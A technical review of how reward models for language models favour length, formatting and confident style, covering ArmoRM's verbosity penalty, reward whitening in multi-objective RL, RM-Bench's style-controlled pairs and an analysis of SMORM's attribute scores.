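In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue that fixed weights are too rigid, because safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and much less when a student wants help with algebra. Their model, ArmoRM, computes the weights separately for each prompt.

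The team first merged eight datasets of rated answers, covering 19 objectives in total. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and a coding dataset supply five objectives each, and the other datasets cover safety and overall quality. The team rescaled all ratings to between 0 and 1. It kept similar objectives separate, such as helpfulness in HelpSteer and helpfulness in UltraFeedback, because human annotators rated the first and GPT-4 rated the second. Most answers have ratings for only a few objectives, so the team left missing ratings out of the loss.

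Wang and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model already trained on preference pairs. They froze this backbone and fitted only a linear layer with 19 outputs on top, using linear regression on a CPU. Because the backbone is frozen, the verbosity head can't influence the other heads, so any correction for length has to come later, when ArmoRM combines the scores.

A second, small network, called the gate, combines the scores. It takes the backbone's representation of the prompt alone and returns 19 nonnegative weights that sum to one. The team trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on about a million pairs from ten preference datasets, keeping everything else frozen.

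Non-negative weights create a problem with length. Most of the 19 objectives correlated strongly with verbosity, and a gate that can only add scores can't subtract verbosity. If every score in a sum tends to rise with verbosity, the sum usually does too. So before the gate applies its weights, ArmoRM adjusts each objective $r_i$ with a penalty:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}, \qquad \text{with } \lambda_i \text{ chosen so that } \operatorname{Corr}_{\mathcal D}(r_i',\, r_{\text{verbose}}) = 0 .$$

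Here $r_{\text{verbose}}$ is the output of the head trained on HelpSteer's verbosity ratings, and $\mathcal D$ is a reference set of answers (the team used UltraFeedback). The final reward is the sum of the adjusted scores, weighted by the gate.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, while an ordinary pairwise model of the same size scored 83.6 and NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model scored 89.3. Wang and colleagues did not test ArmoRM without the penalty, so its gain over the pairwise model could come entirely from the ratings and the gate.

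### What the penalty removes

The arithmetic is simplest with Pearson correlation, the usual measure of how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Setting the covariance of $r_i'$ and $r_{\text{verbose}}$ to zero gives

$$\lambda_i = \rho\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_v}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(r_i') = \sigma_i^2\,(1-\rho^2).$$

Suppose an objective has a standard deviation of 1, verbosity has a standard deviation of 0.5, and their correlation is 0.6. Then $\lambda_i = 0.6 \times 1/0.5 = 1.2$. The variance of the adjusted score is $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$, 36 per cent lower than before.

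The penalty is the same whatever causes the two scores to correlate. Suppose the objective measures quality perfectly and correlates with verbosity only because longer answers in the reference set include steps that shorter ones leave out. An answer one standard deviation (0.5 points) more verbose is then 0.6 points better on average. The penalty is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 points, so the two answers receive the same score. If the extra steps improved the longer answer by only 0.3 points, it would score below the shorter one despite being better. The variance falls by the same 36 per cent whether the penalty removes bias or real quality.

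The correlation is also zero only on the reference data. If $\lambda_i$ stays at 1.2 and new answers have the same standard deviations but an original correlation of 0.8, the adjusted score still correlates with verbosity at 0.32. If the original correlation is 0.2, the penalty is too large and the adjusted score correlates at −0.38, a bias against long answers. Even on the reference data, the correlation is computed across answers to all prompts, whereas a reward model has to rank answers to the same prompt, where the correlation may differ. And UltraFeedback has no verbosity ratings, so "verbosity" here means the head's own predictions, which may miss some of what makes an answer long.

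ArmoRM itself used Spearman correlation, which compares the ranks of the scores instead of their values. The formula for $\lambda_i$ no longer applies, because changing the penalty also changes the ranks. With Pearson correlation, if every adjusted objective has zero correlation with verbosity, so does any sum of them with fixed weights. Spearman correlation doesn't guarantee this, and the gate's weights aren't fixed either, so the final reward could still correlate with verbosity, even on UltraFeedback.

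### ArmoRM on other answers

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) used ArmoRM as the reward for general chat and found that the length bias remained on conversations that differed from those in UltraFeedback, ArmoRM's reference data. The paper therefore also reports a second version of the score that removes the effect of length, estimated separately for each policy.

Nadaf (2026) ran a more direct test with *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the internals of reward models. The test scores pairs of answers with the same content but different styles, then divides the average change in reward by the standard deviation of the changes. Length had almost no effect on ArmoRM's reward (−0.02), but a confident tone raised it (2.40), as did headers and bullet points (0.91). Skywork-Reward, which has a single score and no verbosity penalty like ArmoRM's, gave lower rewards for all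 three.

This pattern would make sense if ArmoRM's penalty had corrected for length and left other style features uncorrected, since it targets only length. But the length result comes from three pairs, and the other two results come from two pairs each. With so few pairs, large gains and losses could also cancel out to give an average near zero. Nadaf treats the figures as indications only and recommends at least 30 pairs per feature.

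Nadaf also looked inside the two models for a direction in their internal activations that separates verbose from concise answers, and compared it with the direction of the reward. The cosine between the two directions, which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.052 for ArmoRM and 0.323 for Skywork-Reward. Verbosity was the only one of six concepts with a negative value in ArmoRM. For this analysis, however, Nadaf represented ArmoRM's reward by the plain average of its 19 objectives, without the gate or the penalty, so the result can't show that the penalty works. The two kinds of test also gave conflicting results for Skywork-Reward, which scored the longer answers lower even though its reward direction was positively aligned with verbosity.

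The part of the network responsible for a bias may also be hard to find. Nadaf ranked ArmoRM's 64 main components by how much each appeared to add to the score, and again by how much the score changed when Nadaf replaced the component's output with its output on the rejected answer. The two rankings were essentially unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.027, though Nadaf compared them on only one pair for each of three qualities.

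### Leaving the trade-off to the user

ArmoRM's penalty assumes that one correction is right for everybody. Yet some readers want a thorough answer and others a short one, and neither group is wrong. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, let the user choose. Their method, Directional Preference Alignment, represents a preference as two numbers whose squares sum to one, and uses them as weights:

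$$R = v_1 \cdot \text{helpfulness} + v_2 \cdot \text{verbosity}, \qquad v_1^2 + v_2^2 = 1 .$$

Two answers are rated from 0 to 100 on helpfulness and verbosity, and the reward is a weighted sum of the two ratings. The first answer gets 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and the second gets 62 and 40. Someone who cares only about helpfulness chooses the weights (1, 0), which give the first answer the higher reward, 70 to 62. The weights (0.8, −0.6) penalize verbosity and give the shorter second answer the higher reward, 25.6 to 20.

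The user writes the two weights into the instructions at the start of a conversation, and a single policy adapts to them. To train it, the team sampled five pairs of weights for each prompt, generated 16 answers for each pair, kept the one with the highest $R$ and fine-tuned the policy on the results. They repeated this for four rounds. The verbosity weight ranged from −0.71 to 0. The team used no positive weights because they reasoned that helpfulness and verbosity already correlate positively, so training for helpfulness alone would make the policy wordier.

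By the same reasoning, the setting (1, 0) keeps any length bias in the helpfulness score. A user would have to guess a negative weight to offset it.

In experiments with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the team's own reward model rated the new policy above a conventionally trained one, with more helpfulness for the same verbosity. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two as comparable. Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo differ in which responses they rate highly, and warn that the method can amplify any bias in its reward model.

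### Decorrelating rewards before adding them

More recent work treats correlation between scores as a general problem of reinforcement learning with several rewards. If two rewards partly measure the same thing, adding them counts the shared part twice. This work builds on algorithms that sample a group of answers to each prompt and compute each answer's advantage, which is how far its reward is above or below the group's average.

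Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, applied a remedy to LongCat-Flash, a language model from the Chinese company Meituan. Their method, RDPO, first puts the rewards on a common scale and compresses extreme gaps, so that a single outlying answer can't dominate the update. It then multiplies the vector of advantages $A$ by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a step known as whitening, and adds up the results:

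$$A_{\text{sum}} = \mathbf 1^\top \Sigma^{-1/2} A .$$

One of the rewards is for brevity. An answer gets full marks if it is no longer than the base model's average successful answer to the same prompt, and progressively fewer as it gets longer than that. The team limits this reward when an answer fails its main task, so that wrong answers don't benefit from being short.

Whitening two rewards with equal variance does not change how their sum ranks the answers to a prompt. If their correlation is $\rho$, the formula reduces to $(A_1 + A_2)/\sqrt{1+\rho}$, which is the plain sum on a different scale. Three of the four tasks in the training run had exactly two rewards, such as correctness and length for mathematics, so whitening could change the ranking in those tasks only if the variances were unequal.

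Whitening divides the variation shared by the quality and length scores evenly between them, while ArmoRM's penalty assigns all of it to verbosity. If quality and length have a correlation of 0.6, the whitened quality component still correlates with the original length score at 0.32.

On a smaller model from the same family, whitening alone raised accuracy on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, from 78.6 to 81.3. The full method reached 83.6, but its creative-writing score fell from 24.0 to 21.5. On LongCat-Flash, RDPO scored higher on creative writing, at 89.0 against 82.5 for GRPO, a standard method that adds the raw rewards. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of whitening from that of rescaling, and Bai and colleagues don't report answer lengths.

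*CorrGRPO* (2026) keeps the summed reward and changes only the number that divides it, which it computes from correlations instead of covariances so that a reward with a large scale doesn't dominate. This affects the size of each update but not which answer in a group scores highest, so it can't remove a preference for length.

With unequal weights, whitening does change the ranking, and can even reverse a reward. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, prove that with two rewards weighted $a > b > 0$, the lighter one ends up with a negative weight exactly when

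$$\rho > \frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}.$$

For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. The team saw this effect when training a small model on mathematics problems, with a weight of 1 for accuracy and 0.3 for formatting the answer as instructed. The two rewards initially had a correlation of about 0.98, which changed the weights to 2.94 for accuracy and −2.01 for formatting. During training, accuracy kept rising while the formatting reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

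In another experiment, on calling software tools, the team gave a weight of 0.3 to a reward that rose with length. At the average correlations during training, whitening turned this weight into −0.15, so a developer who wanted slightly longer answers would have penalised length that accuracy and format didn't predict. Whitening and a change in how the method normalised rewards together produced a higher training reward than the standard approach in all seven runs. Accuracy on new prompts was no better, at 0.438 against 0.446 for the standard approach, and Olaleye and colleagues do not recommend the method for improving accuracy.

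## Measuring style differences between two answers

Correcting for verbosity requires measuring it. ArmoRM's penalty uses the output of a verbosity head, while RDPO's brevity reward compares an answer's length with that of the base model's successful answers. The two measures can rank the same pair of answers differently by verbosity.

### Counts, ratings and predictions

The simplest measures are counts of tokens, characters or Markdown headings, and readability scores based on word and sentence length. Counts are reproducible, but they don't account for the request. An answer of 300 tokens is long for a yes-or-no question and short for an essay. Readability formulas also assume ordinary prose, so their scores tell you little about an answer that is mostly code.

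A person or language model rating verbosity or complexity can take the request into account, as with HelpSteer2's verbosity scale. Ratings are noisy, though, and subtracting one from another adds the variances of their independent errors. If each rating has an independent error with a variance of 0.25, the difference has an error variance of 0.5. Errors that affect both answers equally, such as an annotator's general strictness, cancel out.

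An attribute head predicts the rating an answer would get for a trait such as verbosity. It always gives the same answer the same score, which makes its errors harder to notice. A head that has learned to judge verbosity mainly by length will consistently fail to identify short, repetitive answers as verbose. Training on squared error also pulls uncertain predictions towards the average rating, so the head's scores usually vary less than the ratings do.

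Length, verbosity and complexity are also different properties. A two-line contract clause can be complex, and a thousand-word bedtime story can be simple. The story also isn't verbose if the user asked for a thousand words.

### Five statistics that can disagree

The six preference pairs below are invented. Each figure is the chosen answer's value minus the rejected answer's. Annotators rated verbosity and quality from 0 to 4.

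| Pair | Length (tokens) | Verbosity rating | Quality rating | Reward margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +500 | +2 | +4 | 1.5 |
| B | +300 | +1 | +2 | 0.7 |
| C | −100 | 0 | +2 | 1.1 |
| D | −100 | +1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| E | −200 | −1 | +1 | 0.7 |
| F | −100 | −1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The chosen answers are 50 tokens longer on average, but the longer answer wins only two of the six pairs, or 33 per cent. The mean is positive because two very long winners outweigh four short ones. By verbosity rating, the wordier answer wins three of the five pairs that aren't tied, one more than by length, because the chosen answer in pair D is shorter than the rejected one but has a higher verbosity rating.

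The variance of the length differences is their average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 257 tokens here. Variance does not measure direction, so swapping the labels in all six pairs would leave it unchanged, but would change the mean to −50 tokens and the longer answer's share of wins to 67 per cent.

These three statistics describe the labels and would be the same for any reward model. The other two involve the reward margin. Its correlation with the length difference is 0.62, which suggests that this reward model favours long answers. But the two long winners are also much better than the answers they beat. A regression can separate the two influences. Write $d$ for the length difference in hundreds of tokens, $q$ for the quality difference and $m$ for the reward margin, and fit

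$$m = \beta\, d + \gamma\, q .$$

The equation has no constant term because swapping the two answers must reverse the sign of the margin. The invented data fit it exactly with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\beta = -0.1$. So if two answers are equal in quality, this reward model scores the longer one 0.1 points lower for every extra 100 tokens, despite the positive correlation. Leaving quality out of the regression changes $\beta$ to +0.17.

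$\beta$ comes closest of the five statistics to the definition of length bias, but it depends on the quality ratings. If the ratings are noisy, $\beta$ includes part of the effect of quality and would tend to fall somewhere between −0.1 and +0.17. Any feature missing from the regression, such as formatting, can distort $\beta$ in the same way.

### Correlation across prompts and within a prompt

Researchers sometimes correlate length with reward over all the answers in a dataset, which mixes comparisons between answers to the same prompt with comparisons between prompts. Suppose a yes-or-no question has answers of 10 and 50 tokens, with rewards of 2.0 and 1.5, and a request for an explanation has answers of 300 and 400 tokens, with rewards of 4.0 and 3.5. The shorter answer scores higher for each prompt, but the correlation over all four answers is +0.89 because the second prompt has both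 longer answers and higher rewards.

The pooled correlation is also partly arbitrary, because preference pairs don't determine the overall level of the rewards for each prompt. Subtracting 3 from both rewards for the second prompt changes the correlation from +0.89 to −0.97. To avoid this, an analyst can subtract each prompt's average length and reward before computing the correlation, or use pairwise differences.

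### Style control in public rankings

Two public rankings of chatbots use regressions like the one above. Chatbot Arena asks visitors to vote between two anonymous answers and fits a Bradley-Terry model in which each chatbot has one strength. In August 2024 its operators introduced style control, which adds the style differences between the two answers to the equation:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma^\top z\big).$$

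Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the chatbots' strengths, $z$ lists the differences in length and Markdown formatting, and $\gamma$ measures how much each difference sways voters. The ranking then uses the strengths alone.

AlpacaEval uses a language model as a judge to compare a chatbot's answers with those of a fixed baseline. Dubois and colleagues introduced AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate in 2024. They fit a similar regression to the judge's choices and use it to predict what the win rate would be if both sides' answers were equally long.

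Controlling for length can reverse a ranking. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PiKa*, compared two versions of the same Llama model, one trained on their own dataset and the other on an older one, Magpie-Pro. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the Magpie-Pro version had the higher raw win rate, 28.5 per cent to 27.6 per cent. After length control, it fell behind, 20.2 per cent to 29.0 per cent.

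Neither regression measures the quality of individual answers. Chatbot Arena's regression accounts for quality only through each chatbot's overall strength. If a chatbot's longer answers also tend to be better, the regression attributes their extra wins to length.

### How RM-Bench varies style and correctness

A benchmark can avoid this problem by taking answers already known to be right or wrong and rewriting them in several styles. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the need with three one-sentence answers about Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave 4.48 to the correct answer and 4.47 to one that wrongly said "entanglement" instead of "superposition". A third answer, with the same error and an extra clause about paradoxes, scored 4.66, which is 0.19 higher than the wrong answer without the clause.

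RM-Bench covers four domains, and the source of the wrong answers depends on the domain:

- **Chat (183 prompts).** GPT-4o answered factual questions. The team then prompted it, with 23 worked examples, to plant an error in each answer, and human annotators checked both versions.
- **Mathematics (529) and code (228).** Nobody planted errors. The team sampled several GPT-4o answers to each problem and used answer keys or unit tests to pick one right and one wrong.
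- **Safety (441).** For 157 harmless prompts that sound alarming, the wrong answer is a needless refusal. For 284 harmful prompts, the wrong answer complies. An uncensored Llama model wrote these harmful answers, so here the two answers come from different models.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) ranks three styles of answer, from concise through detailed plain text to detailed with Markdown formatting. The Markdown style is GPT-4o's usual one. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each answer as detailed plain text, then summarise that text to produce the concise version. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine pairs per prompt. A pair is Easy if the right answer has the higher rank, Normal if the ranks are equal, and Hard if the wrong answer has the higher rank.

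| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right: detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Each accuracy score is the average of its three cells, and the overall score averages the four domains. A reward model whose scores did not depend on style would have the same accuracy on Easy, Normal and Hard. One that always chose the answer with the higher style rank would get 100 per cent on Easy and 0 on Hard. It would get 50 per cent on Normal if it picked at random between answers of equal rank.

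A high Hard score alone doesn't show that a model is unbiased, because a bias against long answers also raises it. SOLAR-10.7B, which Liu and colleagues tested, scored 57.5 on Easy and 69.4 on Hard. Large changes can also cancel out in the average. Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted a reward model's training data and raised its Hard score by 14.2 points, but its Easy score fell by 14.0 and its overall score barely changed.

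The style variants are not perfectly matched. In chat, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and the detailed right ones 351, so a preference for length lowers Normal accuracy there too. In safety, removing the Markdown cut the right answers from 385 tokens to 172, which suggests that the rewriting also removed content. The match is much closer in mathematics, where the right and wrong answers in each style differ by less than 1 per cent in average length.

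Liu and colleagues tested whether RM-Bench scores predict policy performance, using four reward models and the policies trained on them with PPO. The correlation between the scores and the policies' performance on mathematics, code and safety tasks was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. With only four reward models, neither correlation is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

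### RM-Bench scores from 2024 to 2026

The 2024 results allow a first comparison between reward models that return a single score and those with several attribute heads. Liu and colleagues report results for Skywork-Reward, which returns a single score, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-340B, which has five attribute heads. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports ArmoRM's results and introduces F/S-RM, which can reason in writing before it judges. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports results for the two newer Skywork models, which also return a single score.

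| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B (2024) | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| ArmoRM 8B (2024) | 82.2 | 71.0 | 49.8 | 67.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (2025) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, more data (2025) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 |
| F/S-RM 8B, always reasoning (2026) | 89.5 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 88.2 |

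Skywork-Reward had the highest average of 2024 but was right less than half the time on Hard, and its safety results raised even that score. Its Hard accuracy was 34 per cent in chat, 28 per cent in mathematics and 31 per cent in code, so it must have been about 93 per cent in safety, where right and wrong answers differ most.

The two models with attribute heads did better on Hard and worse on Easy, which suggests a weaker preference for style. But Nemotron is more than forty times the size of Skywork-Reward, and some single-score models did about as well as ArmoRM, such as InternLM2-20B, which scored 50.7 on Hard. *Skywork-Reward-V2* also reports ArmoRM's Hard score as 55.8 instead of 49.8, so a difference of a few points between models from separate papers may mean little.

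Liu and colleagues also tested whether Nemotron's attribute heads separate correctness from verbosity. They plotted both scores for the concise and detailed plain-text answers. The correctness score separated right answers from wrong ones only in safety. In mathematics and code, the two groups largely overlapped. They conclude that the model struggles to separate correctness from other factors. The overlap shows that the correctness head missed subtle errors, but not that verbosity affected its score. Testing that would require comparing the correctness scores of the concise and detailed versions of the same answer.

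*RLBFF* (2025) provides a more controlled comparison of two 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same data. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 82.9 on Easy, 73.9 on Normal and 56.6 on Hard. The other model, which judges answers against a stated principle, scored 80.2, 73.7 and 63.7. It was no better at identifying the correct answer when styles matched, but it less often preferred a wrong answer because of its style.

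Some reward models now score above 90, but many remain far below that. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) reports an average of 91.5 for a 27-billion-parameter judge, just under the 92.8 of the much smaller Skywork-Reward-V2. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) reports 76.1 for an 8-billion-parameter judge that lists the differences between two answers before it decides. Its comparison leaves out Skywork-Reward-V2.

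The gap between Easy and Hard can be smaller even when style has just as much influence. Suppose the content part of the reward margin follows a bell curve across pairs, and a higher style rank adds a fixed amount. Nemotron's Easy and Hard scores then imply that style shifts the margin by 0.36 standard deviations. The scores of the first Skywork-Reward-V2 model imply a shift of 0.39, although its gap is only 10.5 points, compared with Nemotron's 24.9. On this reading, the newer model scores higher on Hard because it recognises correct content far better, not because style affects its margins less. The shift is smaller for the Skywork model trained on more data (0.23) and for F/S-RM (0.05). These estimates are rough because the scores average over four very different domains.

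### Style features beyond length and Markdown

RM-Bench varies only length and formatting. Liu and colleagues note that one reward model strongly preferred code that came with no explanation, a bias that their benchmark doesn't cover.

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varies four style features (verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth) at two levels each. GPT-4o wrote pairs of answers that took opposite stances on questions about values, such as the importance of family, and rewrote them in all 16 combinations of the four features. Verbosity and reading difficulty therefore vary independently, so researchers can estimate their effects separately.

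The benchmark makes 165,888 comparisons, many of which include a profile of the user's values and preferred style. The correct answer is the one that suits the user, so a verbose answer can be correct for someone who wants detail. The comparisons without a profile measure a model's default preferences. Ghate and colleagues tested four general-purpose language models and two trained reward models, and found that they favoured verbose and confident answers. When an answer fitted the user's values but not their preferred style, the models tended to choose based on style.

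JudgeBiasBench (Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also tests for several biases. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use the JudgeBiasBench subsets on superficial quality and report the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher. They also tested five openly available reward models on RM-Bench's Hard pairings, where the models scored between 44.6 and 60.0 per cent before any correction.

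### How length differences affect what reward models learn

Even an accurate measure can give misleading results on the pairs used to train the reward model, because the model may have memorised them. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured this memorisation in two preference datasets, PRISM and Community. For each dataset, they trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on each of 25 random subsets, with every pair appearing in 20 of them. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability that the 20 models trained on it pick the chosen answer, minus the average for the other five. If those averages are 0.9 and 0.3, the score is 0.6.

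The team then measured how the two answers in each pair differed on 84 features, nine of which covered length, vocabulary and complexity. They trained a small neural network to predict the reward models' performance from these differences and other data about the pair. The reward models tended to pick the chosen answer without having seen the pair before if it was longer or more complex, but often had to memorise the pair if it was shorter or simpler. The most heavily memorised pairs in PRISM had very brief chosen answers, some only one word long.

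A reward model can rank its training pairs correctly, including those in which the shorter answer is better, and still favour longer answers in new pairs. A correlation or regression on the training pairs would then understate its length bias, so an analyst should use pairs the model has not seen.

How strongly the user preferred one answer mattered more for memorisation than length did in both datasets. In PRISM, which chatbot wrote each answer also mattered more than length. Verhoeven and colleagues stress that their results are associations. Chatbots differ in how much they write, so some of the apparent effect of length may come from other traits of the chatbots that people prefer.

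## What a smaller variance in verbosity and complexity shows

SMORM, which trains a preference head and attribute heads on one backbone, scores higher on RM-Bench than a model with attribute heads alone. To explain why, Zhang and colleagues compared the attribute scores of the right and wrong answers in each pair. After joint training, the differences in the complexity and verbosity scores vary much less from pair to pair. They infer that style no longer dominates the model's decisions.

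Variance can fall while the preference for style stays exactly the same, so a smaller variance alone doesn't show that style affects SMORM's scores less. Other figures in the same tables suggest that style does affect them less, mainly because the model has become better at recognising correct content.

### Attribute scores before and after joint training

Zhang and colleagues started from nine published reward models. The two that they class as having attribute heads, Nemotron-340B and ArmoRM, had the lowest accuracy on RM-Bench's Normal pairs, where both answers have the same style. The next model was only 0.1 points ahead, so the pattern is weak. Their explanation splits the reward margin into a content part and a style part:

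$$m = \underbrace{\sum_{k \in U} w_k d_k}_{\text{content}} + \underbrace{\sum_{k \in S} w_k d_k}_{\text{style}} .$$

Here $d_k$ is the right answer's score on attribute $k$ minus the wrong answer's, and $w_k$ is the attribute's weight. The content attributes $U$ are helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and the style attributes $S$ are complexity and verbosity. If the weighted differences sum to 0.2 over the content attributes and −0.3 over the style attributes, the wrong answer scores higher overall.

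To test whether this happens, the team trained a baseline with five attribute heads on HelpSteer2 alone and a SMORM on HelpSteer2 plus 40,000 preference pairs. They then computed the mean and variance of each $d_k$ on RM-Bench. In Hard pairs, the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the right one. The reverse is true in Easy pairs. Each cell gives the baseline's figure, then SMORM's.

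| Attribute | Normal, mean | Normal, variance | Hard, mean | Hard, variance | Easy, mean | Easy, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.08 → 0.43 | 0.83 → 0.62 | 0.26 → 0.28 | 1.02 → 0.70 | −0.11 → 0.57 | 1.32 → 0.67 |
| Correctness | 0.00 → 0.43 | 1.55 → 0.68 | 0.32 → 0.44 | 1.90 → 0.93 | −0.32 → 0.43 | 1.93 → 0.61 |
| Coherence | 0.07 → 0.29 | 0.74 → 0.41 | −0.28 → 0.25 | 0.95 → 0.55 | 0.41 → 0.34 | 1.38 → 0.38 |
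| Complexity | 0.17 → −0.02 | 1.29 → 0.11 | −0.56 → −0.30 | 1.85 → 0.16 | 0.90 → 0.26 | 2.36 → 0.16 |
| Verbosity | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.55 → 0.08 | 0.05 → 0.33 | 0.81 → 0.20 | 0.05 → −0.30 | 0.75 → 0.20 |

Zhang and colleagues describe these figures as normalised but don't say how. They can't have rescaled each attribute's differences to a variance of 1, because the baseline's variance over all pairs is about 2.2 for complexity and 0.7 for verbosity. If they rescaled the two models separately, the sizes of the figures can't be compared between models. The baseline's 0.05 for verbosity on Hard pairs is probably missing a minus sign, because the averages for its correctly and incorrectly ranked pairs are consistent only with a negative value.

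On Normal pairs, the variance fell by 91 per cent for complexity and 85 per cent for verbosity, but by only 25 per cent for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues base their inference on this contrast. The means changed as well. The baseline's correctness head gave right and wrong answers the same average score, while SMORM's scored right answers 0.43 higher on average.

Each model's accuracy can also be calculated from its averages for correctly ranked pairs, incorrectly ranked pairs and all pairs. On Normal pairs, the baseline's helpfulness difference averaged 0.41 when it ranked the pair correctly, −0.31 when it didn't, and 0.08 overall, so it ranked about 54 per cent of them correctly. By the same calculation, joint training raised accuracy from 69 to 76 per cent on Easy, from 54 to 69 on Normal and from 40 to 56 on Hard. Averaged over the three levels, accuracy was 54 per cent for the baseline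 and 67 per cent with joint training. These averages are near the RM-Bench scores that Zhang and colleagues report for Mistral-7B with 40,000 pairs, so the tables probably describe that model.

The same averages only partly support the idea that style caused the baseline's errors. The idea fits the Hard pairs the baseline got wrong, where complexity favoured the wrong answer by 0.75 while helpfulness and correctness were almost level. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a penalty on longer answers made the right answer lose on Easy pairs. But in the Easy pairs the baseline got wrong, complexity favoured the right answer by 0.40, while helpfulness (−0.76) and correctness (−0.87) favoured the wrong one. Unless complexity had a negative weight, style did not cause those errors.

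### When less variance means less noise

The inference is well founded for style-matched pairs. If two answers are equally wordy, an accurate verbosity head gives them the same score, so any difference is an error. Averaging the attribute scores adds these errors to the reward, where they sometimes outweigh differences in content.

Suppose the reward is the plain mean of the five scores, and the content scores add 0.10 to the right answer's margin over the wrong one in every Normal pair. With the baseline's variances, independent errors in the complexity and verbosity scores give that margin a standard deviation of 0.27, so the right answer gets the higher reward about 64 per cent of the time. With SMORM's variances, the standard deviation is 0.09, and this rises to 87 per cent.

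Zhang and colleagues call this spread a prediction bias. But the baseline's mean verbosity difference on Normal pairs is zero, so its errors favour the right answer about as much as the wrong one. Reducing these errors improves accuracy but shows nothing about a preference for long answers, because pairs of equal length can't reveal one, however strong it is.

RM-Bench's Normal pairs are also not perfectly matched. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a user wants to get past a bank's security system, and the concise right answer is an eight-word refusal while the concise wrong one is a 32-word plan. An accurate verbosity head might well score these differently, so part of the variance reflects real differences between the answers.

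### What the style scores do when styles differ

On Hard and Easy pairs, a small variance is less obviously good. Liu and colleagues expect an ideal model to give detailed answers higher verbosity scores than concise ones, regardless of correctness. The verbosity difference should therefore be clearly negative on Hard pairs and clearly positive on Easy ones. A head that gave every answer the same score would have zero variance, but it could not distinguish detailed answers from concise ones.

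SMORM's complexity head passes this test. Its average differences have the right signs, −0.30 on Hard pairs and 0.26 on Easy pairs. They are smaller than the baseline's but larger relative to the standard deviation. On Hard pairs, the average is 0.75 standard deviations from zero, compared with 0.41 for the baseline. So the lower variance seems to come from less noise, a smaller scale or both, and the head still distinguishes plain answers from elaborate ones.

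SMORM's verbosity head fails because its signs are reversed. It scores the right answer as more verbose than the wrong one when the right answer is plainer (0.33 on Hard), and as less verbose when the right answer is more elaborate (−0.30 on Easy). Either the head has learned to score plain answers as wordier, or the normalisation flipped the sign. The baseline barely distinguished plain answers from elaborate ones.

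RM-Bench's design lets us estimate how much style affects each head. Every right and wrong answer appears in all three styles, so subtracting the Hard mean from the Easy mean cancels out the effect of content. Three quarters of the difference is the average change in score when an answer goes from concise to detailed with Markdown. The calculation below restores the missing minus sign.

| Change in score from concise to detailed with Markdown | Baseline | SMORM |
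|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.28 | 0.22 |
| Correctness | −0.48 | −0.01 |
| Coherence | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Complexity | 1.10 | 0.42 |
| Verbosity | 0.08 | −0.47 |
| Mean of all five | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Mean without verbosity | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The plain mean of the five scores became much less sensitive to style, mostly because the reversed verbosity score cancels the effect of style on complexity and helpfulness. In the mean of the other four scores, the effect of style fell only from 0.21 to 0.17, while the right answer's average advantage on Normal pairs rose from 0.08 to 0.28. If the normalised scores are on the scale that the model averages, style now matters less relative to correctness, mainly because the score gap between right and wrong answers has grown.

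### How variance can fall while bias stays the same

The variance of a model's verbosity scores can fall without changing which responses it prefers, most simply through a change of scale. Suppose the model's verbosity differences on two pairs are +2 and −2, which gives a variance of 4. Halving every score turns them into +1 and −1, and the variance falls by 75 per cent to 1. A reward margin of 0.8 becomes 0.4, and every pair keeps the same winner. Uniform halving can't explain SMORM's results, because it would have cut the variance of helpfulness by 75 per cent too. But halving only the verbosity scores and doubling their weight would also leave every decision unchanged.

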